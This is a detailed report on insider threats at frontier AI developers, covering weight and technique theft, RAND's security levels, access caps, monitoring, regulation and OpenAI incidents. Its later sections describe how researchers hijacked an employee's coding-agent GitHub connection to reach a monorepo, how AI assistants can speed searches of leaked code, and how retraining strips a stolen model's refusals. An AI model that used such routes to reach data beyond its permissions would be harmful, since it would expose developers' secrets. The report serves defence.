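# Research habits that weaken insider-threat defenses at AI developers

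## What AI developers need to protect, and where their open habits come from

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organization steals, leaks or sabotages something of value. The term covers employees, contractors and people who recently left, whether they act out of greed, under blackmail or through carelessness. At a company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, many of the insiders who matter are researchers. They learned their trade in a field where people read each other's code, share computers, copy models freely and talk about unfinished work. Defenses against insiders conflict with these habits because they involve limiting access, separating projects, logging who did what and running checks on staff. The open habits all speed up research, but they also increase the number of people who could take something important.

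### Weights, insights and the rest

The best-known asset is the file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the file can run the model without paying to train it. Sella Nevo, who led a study of weight security at the research organization RAND, explained the appeal in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running such a model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

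The thief also escapes the developer's controls. The developer cannot monitor a copy on someone else's machines as it monitors customers of its paid service, and a little further training removes the refusals it built into the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the thief could then distribute the altered model at scale.

Weights become outdated, usually within months, as better models come out. Nevo accepts that this matters for economic competition, though a theft might still save the thief years. It matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after its successor comes out. The most valuable weights are also often ones the public has never used. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers run their best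 models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Some internal versions, which only staff can reach, lack the usual safety filters.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by when developers apply them. Some are used in training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers it toward the ones they prefer. The rest make finished models run faster or answer better.

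This know-how is valuable because it saves computing power. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. At that rate, a developer two years behind on technique needs about eight times the computing power to get the same result. This is an average over many improvements, so no single stolen technique would save that much.

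Stolen weights give a thief one usable model, while a stolen technique gives the ability to build better models over several generations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with RLHF: a rival who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. However, a training method is of little use to someone without computers, data and engineers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows the importance of both methods and resources. It matched leading US models on several benchmarks and reported only $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, with clever methods accounting for at least part of the saving. But that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A small criminal group could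 use stolen weights itself but would probably have to sell a stolen training method to a larger organization.

The two assets are also kept in different places. Weights are a very large file that a company can store on a few guarded servers. An insight may exist at once in code, a design document, a slide and the memories of a dozen people. Experts at RAND's workshop observed that even an idea as consequential as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Protecting only the weights therefore leaves many insights exposed, and if the weights leak, they can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

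Developers also need to protect their code, training data and plans. Code often contains the insights in a form that already works. Training data is expensive to collect and clean. A rival can learn from plans which approaches the company is prioritizing and, just as usefully, which ones it has dropped. An insider can also do harm without taking anything, by corrupting a model or the research that produces it.

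### Who the insiders are, and how a state reaches them

Security agencies disagree about who counts as an insider. *Reducing Insider Risk*, older guidance from the UK government's personnel security authority, CPNI, uses the word only for a person who exploits legitimate access or intends to. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes anyone who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources. The wider definition fits AI developers better, because a researcher can give away a technique without meaning to betray anyone.

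Some insiders want money, a better job or revenge for a missed promotion, and a foreign intelligence service can pay them or offer them a post. Others act from conviction, perhaps believing that a model should be public or that another country should have it, and a patient recruiter can strengthen that belief. A service can also coerce people who do not want to help, for example by threatening relatives who live within its reach. It can also plant someone, and CPNI warns of people who seek a job in order to carry out an insider act. Careless insiders lose a storage device, mistype an email address or say too much at a conference, and a service can use what they expose without recruiting them. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2021), a US agency, counts the people who hold an industry's intellectual capital among the main targets of foreign adversaries, and warns of harm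 from "witting or unwitting" insiders.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group can do the most harm. Part of the reason, according to INSA (2021), a US association for the intelligence and national security field, is that a recruited employee can supply documents along with the context and know-how to use them, while legitimate access hides the employee's purpose. For algorithmic insights, most of the value may be in the context. RAND puts insiders in the middle of its five-level scale of attackers, but this assumes they don't have a leading state's resources behind them.

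How often outsiders recruit or work with malicious insiders is hard to establish. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers roughly 1,100 malicious insiders. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them (14.0%), and 238 (21.3%) had colluded with outsiders. These are not AI cases, and they leave out insiders who were never caught. Delaney and colleagues point out that foreign agents are particularly difficult to catch, so the figures probably understate the role of states.

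Nevo uses a simple calculation to show why trust in individuals is not enough. Suppose a chief executive is 98% sure that each of 50 employees would not leak the weights, and lets all 50 read them. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. Raising confidence in each person to 99.9% gives nearly the same result if the list grows to 1,000 employees. The percentages are only illustrative, the calculation treats each person's conduct as independent of the others', and a would-be thief may fail. Still, it shows why the length of the access list matters as much as the character of the people on it.

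### The public record of theft

The public record of leaked or stolen model weights is limited. In 2024 Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris of two cases in which the weights of a capable model had got out, and no confirmed theft of a closely guarded frontier model appears to have become public since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cautions that evidence on the risks of AI in general is slow to emerge and hard to assess.

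In both of Nevo's cases, someone who already had a model's weights leaked them. In 2023 someone published the weights of Meta's original LLaMA model, which Meta was already giving to almost anyone who asked. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers uploaded Miqu, a model Mistral had shared fairly freely with clients. Nevo treats neither as a serious security failure, since neither company was guarding the weights closely. But both cases show how easily a model can leak once many people have a copy.

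Other kinds of taking are better documented. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, so it requires no stolen file or insider. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists several insider cases, including US charges against a Google employee over trade secrets and the alleged sabotage of model training by a ByteDance intern.

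The lack of known thefts of closely guarded frontier model weights is decent evidence that nobody has posted such a model on the internet, because people would have noticed, but it is poor evidence that nobody has quietly stolen one. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, intruders spent about 14 months inside government and company networks before anyone caught them. Investigators attribute the hack to Russian intelligence. Nevo adds that private victims often play down what they lost. A state that had a copy of a frontier model would gain nothing by announcing it.

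### Where the openness came from

Academic science rewards disclosure. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in a 1942 essay now known as *The Normative Structure of Science*. He described a norm that findings belong to the scientific community, which he called "communism" and later writers tend to call communalism. Discoverers are owed recognition but don't own their findings, and keeping them secret violates the norm. Self-interest also helps the norm survive. Credit goes to whoever discloses first, so ambitious scientists have good reason to publish quickly. Merton was describing an ideal, though. When Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists studying the Apollo moon rocks for a 1974 paper, he found that they also defended a degree of secrecy as protection against rivals.

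Machine learning took the norm further than most fields. In 2001 forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in support of a free online alternative. In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers pledged to boycott *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that charged for access. By then researchers routinely posted papers on public servers as soon as they were ready, often before peer review, and put the code online too. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reported that about three quarters of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading conference, came with code, compared with about half of those accepted the year before. There was also a scientific reason for this openness, since small details of a training run can decide a result and the easiest way to check a claim is to run the program behind it.

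Companies adopted these customs as they hired academic researchers. Google hired Geoffrey Hinton in 2013 and Facebook hired Yann LeCun later that year, and both men kept university posts. Nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004 (Nur Ahmed and colleagues, *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, 2023). Researchers' reputations depended on publishing, so working for a company that forbade it meant giving up their standing in the field. Even Apple, known for its secrecy, relented in December 2016, when its AI research director, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, announced that its researchers could publish.

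Some developers began sharing less of their research soon afterwards. OpenAI had promised at its founding in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, but released it that November. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in detail but did not release the weights. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that papers would have to wait until Google had turned the work into products. Other developers remained more open, including DeepSeek, which published its weights and fairly detailed reports well after 2023.

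This made insiders' knowledge more valuable. Nobody needed to steal the transformer in 2017, because Google put the paper online. Today, a rival that wants a comparable advance from a closed developer has to rediscover it, infer it from the finished product or get it from someone who works there.

Much less had to change inside the companies. A manager can stop a paper without disrupting researchers' daily work, but restricting what colleagues can see interferes with the work itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that research teams often need broad access to training insights in order to apply and refine them, and that engineers and operations staff need many techniques too. Competition therefore gave companies a reason to share a great deal internally while telling rivals nothing. The extent of this sharing surely differs between companies, and outsiders know little about it.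 But developers themselves concede that there is a large gap in their defenses against the most sophisticated insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the security standard the company was then working to.

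## What insider defenses require of a research organization

Two RAND studies describe what closing that gap would take. Nevo led the first, RAND (2024), which covers the theft of model weights. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended its framework to algorithmic insights. Both reports sort attackers into five classes and list the defenses that would probably stop each class. Many of these defenses are ordinary computer security, such as installing updates promptly, but most of the measures aimed at insiders change how researchers work.

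### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. It defines them mainly by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
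| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's support | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

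The OC3 figures describe outside groups. An insider has far less money and expertise but may already have access that a crime syndicate would spend months trying to get. RAND put the two in one class because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Level 3 therefore includes the defenses against both. Limiting what a researcher can do, for example, works against both because an outsider who steals the researcher's password faces the same limits.

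RAND designed each security level to stop the attacker class with the same number. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Weights and insights have separate scales, WSL1 to WSL5 and ISL1 to ISL5, so a developer might protect its weights to level 4 and its insights only to level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. RAND is less confident about the higher levels. A level 3 system "can likely thwart" syndicates and insiders, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

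Level 2 for weights does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore follow industry best practice everywhere and still have little protection against its own staff. Level 3 is not enough against an insider who works for a capable state, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on level 4 to limit how much a planted employee can take and on the vetting at level 5 to keep such a person out.

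### How RAND drew up the lists

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security, but only two specialists in insider threats. The team identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the model weights, mostly from documented attacks on other organizations. Experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. The team generally placed a defense at the lowest level of its framework where attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave remarks or ranges instead of scores. The published scores are therefore the team's estimates of where opinion centered rather than true averages.

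The 2026 report lists 44 vectors, 38 of them from the earlier framework. Most of the six new ones exist because people can say an insight aloud or show it on a screen. They include drawing an expert into conversation, approaching former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten separately in writing, and the team also held eight interviews. The experts judged both the attacks and the defenses, and the team compared the two sets of judgments to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

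Neither study measured whether organizations that adopt these measures lose fewer secrets. The evidence on attacks is also incomplete, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The 2026 panel consisted overwhelmingly of security experts, with one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The people whose daily work would change most therefore had little say, so the panel's judgments are more reliable on threats than on how much the measures would disrupt research. The 2026 report also gives only general findings, whereas the earlier report scored every attack vector, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed about a particular attack.

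RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, not a compliance standard. Experts in the 2024 study largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, argued over the details of level 3, and disagreed about fundamentals at higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Need-to-know sharing and compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels differ by following one request through all of them. One team at a fictional company has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on training data in another team, needs to know how the savings depend on the data. Without insider defenses, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts its messages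 and logs access, but Chen, every other employee, and anyone who steals an employee's password can still open the other team's repository and read everything.

ISL2 introduces need-to-know sharing, so Chen can no longer open the other team's repository. She asks her manager, who asks the team's lead, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data. This answers Chen's question without showing her the recipe. The arrangement relies on managers' judgment and has little formal process, but it already stops researchers from reading another team's code because it looks interesting, or posting a result to the whole company in case someone finds it useful. Both habits are common. Anyone who wants to share more widely has to justify it.

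At ISL3 the company sets up formal compartments. Each has a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement, and the company's access system enforces the list. Someone inside the recipe's compartment writes a summary for Chen that leaves out the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert, because nobody has sent anything between these two compartments before. An insider who tried to collect material from many compartments would trigger a series of these alerts.

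Researchers can no longer ask a friend on another project a quick technical question. They can work on insights only on company-managed devices, can't use USB drives without special permission, and have to clear notes from desks and whiteboards. Software may stop them from taking screenshots or copying text into other programs. The boundaries have to apply to AI tools too, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal material its user isn't allowed to open.

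At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker with full control of the servers Chen's team uses would learn only what her team had already received about the recipe. At ISL5, the top level, the teams work in separate secure facilities and Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on removable media under a two-person rule.

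This illustrative story assumes that a summary is enough. That will often be true for a narrow question like Chen's, but it is less likely when a researcher doesn't yet know which detail matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in a single compartment is particularly hard in AI research, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

### How many people can reach the weights

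Because weights are files, a developer can count the people who can access them. At WSL2, that can still be the whole development team. At WSL3, RAND caps the number by kind of access. At most 20 people may be able to copy the weights, at most 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 100 may run their own code on them through a channel that restricts what comes out. These caps end the practice of giving everyone on a project access to the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights.

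Nevo's arithmetic explains the caps and also applies to yearly risk. Suppose each person with access has a probability p of being compromised by an attacker in a given year, through bribery, threats or a stolen password. If these events are independent, the probability that at least one of n people is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, that probability is about 2% for 20 people, about 5% for 50, just under 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. For the group of 50, it rises to about 22% over five years.

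Assuming independence leaves out causes that can affect many people. A flaw in the login system may expose every account at once, and a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee can use that person to approach others. For a given average risk, links like these tend to make incidents rarer but larger. In the extreme case, where either all 1,000 people were compromised or none were, the yearly chance of an incident would be only 0.1%, but an incident would give the attacker control of everyone.

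The formula also treats p as fixed, although attackers choose their targets. They have more chances to find someone with debts or a grievance on a long list, but they can concentrate on a few people when the list is short, which probably raises the risk to each. Cutting a list from 1,000 people to 50 may therefore help less than the formula predicts. It should still help, partly because a security team can protect and watch 50 people much more closely.

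RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts that number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. As a partial solution, RAND proposes letting more people use the weights without being able to take them.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a secured system in a given time. RAND gives the example of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Frontier models can fill a terabyte or more, and copying one terabyte at that rate would take about 285 years. A thief might not need the whole file, because a compressed copy or part of the model could still be useful. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful portion is at least ten times smaller than the file. Copying a tenth of a terabyte would still take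 more than 28 years.

The experts disagree here too, with some calling such limits very useful and easy to live with and others calling them ineffective and severely disruptive. The limits conflict with researchers' habit of loading weights straight into whatever tool they like. RAND noted in 2024 that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gave users full access to the weights and so met none of RAND's conditions for level 3.

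### Temporary rights and second approvals

Access lists tend to grow because people rarely give up access. A researcher who moves to a new project may keep the old permissions in case a former teammate needs help, and an engineer may hold administrator rights permanently in case of an emergency. Each leftover permission adds to n in the formula.

ISL3 replaces these standing rights with temporary ones. An administrator requests extra powers for a stated task and gets credentials that soon expire. The system then removes the powers automatically and records how the person used them. RAND's rule for weights is that nobody has persistent access, so people have to renew their permissions periodically. People do routine work on ordinary accounts with few privileges.

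Two-party authorization means that a sensitive action needs a second person's approval. At WSL3, at least two people must approve every change to sensitive code, such as the programs that control access to the weights. Making a full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. At ISL4, nobody may open the most sensitive insights alone.

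WSL4 requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that guards the weights and putting it into effect, so a researcher can no longer fix that code late at night and use the change immediately. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing a harmful change on one and approving it on another before anyone wakes up. RAND also warns that approval rules are useless if the software has an option to force a change through, or if people can reach the same files another way.

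A second approver helps most when the two approvers' risks of being compromised are independent. In that case, if each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that both are compromised is one in a million. But if an attacker who has compromised one has a 10% chance of compromising the other, perhaps because they are close friends, the chance that both are compromised is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The 10% is only illustrative, but the risk of such a link is a reason for developers to choose approvers from different teams and to avoid having the same two people always approve each other's work.

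### Monitoring

Insiders can still misuse access they legitimately need, and monitoring is meant to catch those who do. At level 3, a developer runs behavioral monitoring software, which learns how each person normally uses the systems and flags departures from that pattern. A sudden rise in downloads or a new route into a compartment would trigger an alert. Other software scans for sensitive data leaving the network. Security staff also check desks and devices at random.

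RAND recommends background checks on all employees at this level, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. It also wants staff to know how to report suspicious conduct, because the US Department of Defense found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

Monitoring discourages exploration that a researcher can't easily explain. Someone who opens an unfamiliar project's files out of curiosity can trigger the same alert as someone preparing to steal them, so a security officer has to ask why they opened them. Normal behavior is also harder to define in a company where people often change what they work on, so alerts are likely to be less reliable there than in an office where everyone does much the same work each day.

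ISL4 adds monitoring of staff beyond their computer use. The security team combines building-entry records with information about travel, unusual meetings, and the content of communications. People with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. Staff may be searched when they leave a secure area. Those in powerful roles must take vacations, because whoever fills in for them might notice something wrong. The company can also give different people slightly different versions of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

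### Vetted staff and fixed workplaces

The highest levels restrict who can do the work and where. At ISL4, people may connect remotely only from approved, fixed locations, which rules out hotels and shared offices. They need permission for some foreign travel, and the company reviews papers and blog posts that might touch on sensitive work. ISL5 bans all remote work on insights. People may discuss the insights only inside approved areas, and some may have to live on or next to the site.

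ISL5 also requires that only people with a security clearance from one country's government, or an equivalent check, have access to particular insights, and that the company not routinely share those insights with foreign nationals. An AI developer could then no longer hire the strongest candidate from anywhere in the world and put that person straight to work on its most valuable research.

Companies can't grant government clearances. *AI Security Priorities* says governments and companies should work together on tasks including vetting designed for sensitive AI work, because no company can handle state threats alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL5 to take longer to reach than any other level, since building and accrediting the facilities alone can take years. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5 security for model weights, partly because some of the necessary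 hardware did not exist. The experts in the 2026 study disagreed about whether even the feasible measures offered enough protection to justify the disruption.

### What governments ask

Legal duties are much less detailed than RAND's lists. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to defend against insider threats. The listed measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, and restrictions on who has that access. These resemble parts of RAND's level 3. Under the Act, the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying duties on August 2,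 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification by "internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders but lets the developer choose its defenses. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective January 1, 2027, takes a similar approach. The European insider measures and the California clause both concern weights, so a developer could satisfy them and still let all its staff read its training methods.

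The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, it presented an executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place and to have an independent auditor assess them (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board will review the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against unintended system access.

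None of these commitments is specific to insiders. An auditor could reasonably treat staff access to weights and research as part of a company's internal controls, depending on what the company asks the auditor to examine. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later.

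## Code, documents and chat that all staff can read

To protect its methods, a developer has to limit who can read its code, internal documents and chat history. Researchers have practical reasons to want access to all of this, including material from other people's projects. But each account with such wide access can expose most of the company's work if its owner is careless, bribed or hacked.

### Why researchers want to read everything

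One reason to let all staff read code is that a researcher who needs to filter web text or restart a crashed training run can reuse code that a colleague has already tested. Google's shared code is an unusually well-documented example. In *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016), Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg reported that about 95% of the company's software developers shared one repository, a store of about two billion lines of code with a record of every change. This encouraged reuse and let an engineer update a common component and everything that depended on it in a single change.

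Open access also helps with debugging. Faults in machine learning often produce no error message. A mislabeled batch of data may only make a model slightly worse, and the cause may lie in code that another team wrote. Staff who can read everything can trace the problem across teams the same afternoon, without first having to persuade another team to look for a fault that may not be theirs.

Researchers also want to know what has already failed. According to Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent just over a year at OpenAI, most ideas there began as small experiments, and the promising ones went into a bigger run (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rest seldom lead to a paper, so the only trace may be an abandoned piece of code or an old chat thread. Finding it can keep a colleague, or a thief, from repeating the failed experiment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in sorting their experts'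 remarks, counted knowing what doesn't work as part of what makes an insight useful. They also list abandoned repositories among the places where sensitive techniques may survive.

Open records help new staff. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in the little more than a year that French-Owen worked there, so at least two-thirds of the staff when he left had joined during that time. They had too few experienced colleagues to explain everything. The code was also uneven, with libraries by Google veterans next to throwaway notebooks by people fresh from their doctorates, and the company enforced no general style rules. At a company like that, reading the code is often the only way to find out what it does.

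### How one account reaches most projects

A monorepo is a single repository that holds most of a company's code. On GitHub, the code-hosting service that OpenAI uses, read access covers a whole repository. A company can require the owners of a folder to approve any change to it, but Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that such rules don't limit what an account can see. An engineer who works on the billing page may therefore be able to read the code for an unreleased training method.

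Monitoring is also less useful in this setting. Git, the program GitHub runs on, normally copies a repository to the engineer's machine, along with its history, which includes deleted files. The engineer can then open any file without the company's servers recording it. Engineers at companies with very large repositories often copy only part of them, but copying a lot of code is still ordinary, so software that looks for unusual behavior has little to flag.

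Chat can be just as open. Slack, a workplace messaging service, divides conversations into channels. Any member of a company's workspace can search and read a "public" channel without joining it, as Slack confirmed (quoted in Willison, 2024). A researcher who posts a result in a channel with a dozen members may not realize that everyone in the workspace can read it. According to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*, French-Owen found that OpenAI relied on Slack for almost everything and hardly used email, though some workspaces needed special permission and the company guarded its finances closely.

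People often let anyone at the company open their documents too, because this saves them from answering requests for access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that tools such as Google Docs and Notion fill up over the years with descriptions of insights. Drafts of talks, papers and grant applications can also contain them.

Letting all staff read everything makes each project more likely to leak. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff and 50 projects, and each person works on two. If everything is open, a thief who gets any one account can read all 50 projects. If people can read only their own projects, the thief can read two, and the average project can be read from 40 accounts. At a yearly risk of 0.1% per account, Nevo's arithmetic again gives a 63% chance that a thief gets at least one account, whether access is open or restricted. But the chance that a particular project leaks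 is 63% with open access and about 4% with restricted access.

Dividing the code this way does little to prevent a break-in, but it greatly reduces the loss. Real companies would gain less than the example suggests, because projects use some of the same code and the engineers who run shared systems need to see a lot of it.

A company can restrict who reads some of the code in a monorepo. Potvin and Levenberg wrote that Google's in-house system could set permissions for individual files, and that Google restricted some business-critical algorithms this way while leaving most code visible. A company on GitHub has to put the code it wants to restrict in separate repositories.

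### What staff and outsiders could reach at OpenAI

Outsiders know more about this habit at OpenAI than at its rivals, largely because people have talked to reporters, and other large developers may give their staff as much access or more. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November 2026 Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, where anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where some employees feared a determined person could find crucial information. Staff had raised security concerns with management since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

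OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models. One of Reuters' sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

These accounts are largely compatible. The sources were partly describing the past, and a company can restrict access to its most valuable projects while leaving many others open. OpenAI's reply is more reassuring about weights than about techniques, because it covers only "much of" the most sensitive work, and a useful training method may not count as a critical detail of any one model. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report whose sources said the company's repository contained its "algorithmic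 secrets". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, unless the two sides mean different things by a secret.

The Journal was reporting on a break-in by the security startup Hacktron that became public in September 2026. Three of its researchers started from OpenAI's public user forum that summer. Flaws in the forum and the login system let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. One of these people was an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex, the company's coding agent, to OpenAI's GitHub, and the researchers used that connection to reach the monorepo. They opened one harmless pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can discuss before accepting it, and went no further.

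The Hacktron AI researchers had needed less than 72 hours, Plumb reports, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after they told the company. They received a $6,500 bounty, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les chercheurs de Hacktron AI ont utilisé Claude pour pirater OpenAI*.

The researchers didn't read any source code or test what else they could open, so it's unclear how much of OpenAI's research they could have reached. Still, an account normally needs permission to read a private repository before it can propose changes there, and on GitHub that permission covers the whole repository. Hacktron thought its theoretical reach "was huge", because people can also connect Slack and email to ChatGPT and Codex. Nobody at OpenAI had to cooperate or make a mistake that day. A dishonest employee who already had the same access wouldn't have needed to find a flaw to use it.

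Another incident in 2026 had a narrower reach. Attackers used tampered open-source software to compromise two OpenAI employees' devices, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*. OpenAI said that the attackers reached a limited subset of its internal repositories and stole a few credentials, and that it found no evidence of harm to its core intellectual property. The limited access fits the company's claim that it keeps some code separate, although the two employees may have had less access than most.

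Research can also leak through chat alone. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the separate systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the separation protected the models but not the ideas employees discussed. Executives told staff in April 2023 but made no public announcement, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Woollacott, in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, quotes a warning that more sophisticated intruders might also leave hidden ways back in.

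### How AI assistants change the problem

Until recently, a thief with access to everything still had to find the valuable parts. Reading a million lines of code at one line a second would take about 278 hours, or roughly seven working weeks. Most of it would be dull, and the interesting files might have unhelpful names. Reuters' sources thought the density of OpenAI's monorepo may have deterred some potential attackers for this reason. An AI agent can now search that much code quickly, follow the connections between files and explain what it finds to someone who doesn't know the code.

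Chat and documents have also lost the protection of being hard to search. A person looking for a project's results once had to guess which channel to search and which words its members used. An AI assistant can try many phrasings and combine a remark in one thread with a number in another. This also helps honest staff, so developers would find it hard to give up. In October 2026, an OpenAI engineer was charged with hiding a recording device in a conference room. A court filing alleges that the engineer had used a staff AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

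How much an assistant can find depends on whose permissions it uses. Many assistants act with the permissions of the employee who runs them, so they can read any file that the employee could open by hand. Most people can open far more than they ever do, such as the folders of a project they left two years ago or documents that a stranger shared with the whole company. These unused permissions did little harm when their owners had forgotten about them, but an assistant may use them to answer any question.

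An assistant may instead have its own account, with wider access than the people who use it. A company might set one up this way so that it can answer questions about the whole codebase. This creates the leak between compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about, even if the user doesn't intend it. When a researcher asks for a faster way to do a calculation, the assistant may suggest another team's secret method.

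If a company trains a model on its own code, some of the code's contents end up in the weights, where access lists can't separate one team's knowledge from another's. From the second level of RAND's framework up, companies should therefore review any use of sensitive research documents as training data and keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary as the documents. At the fourth level, any AI code assistants must run locally.

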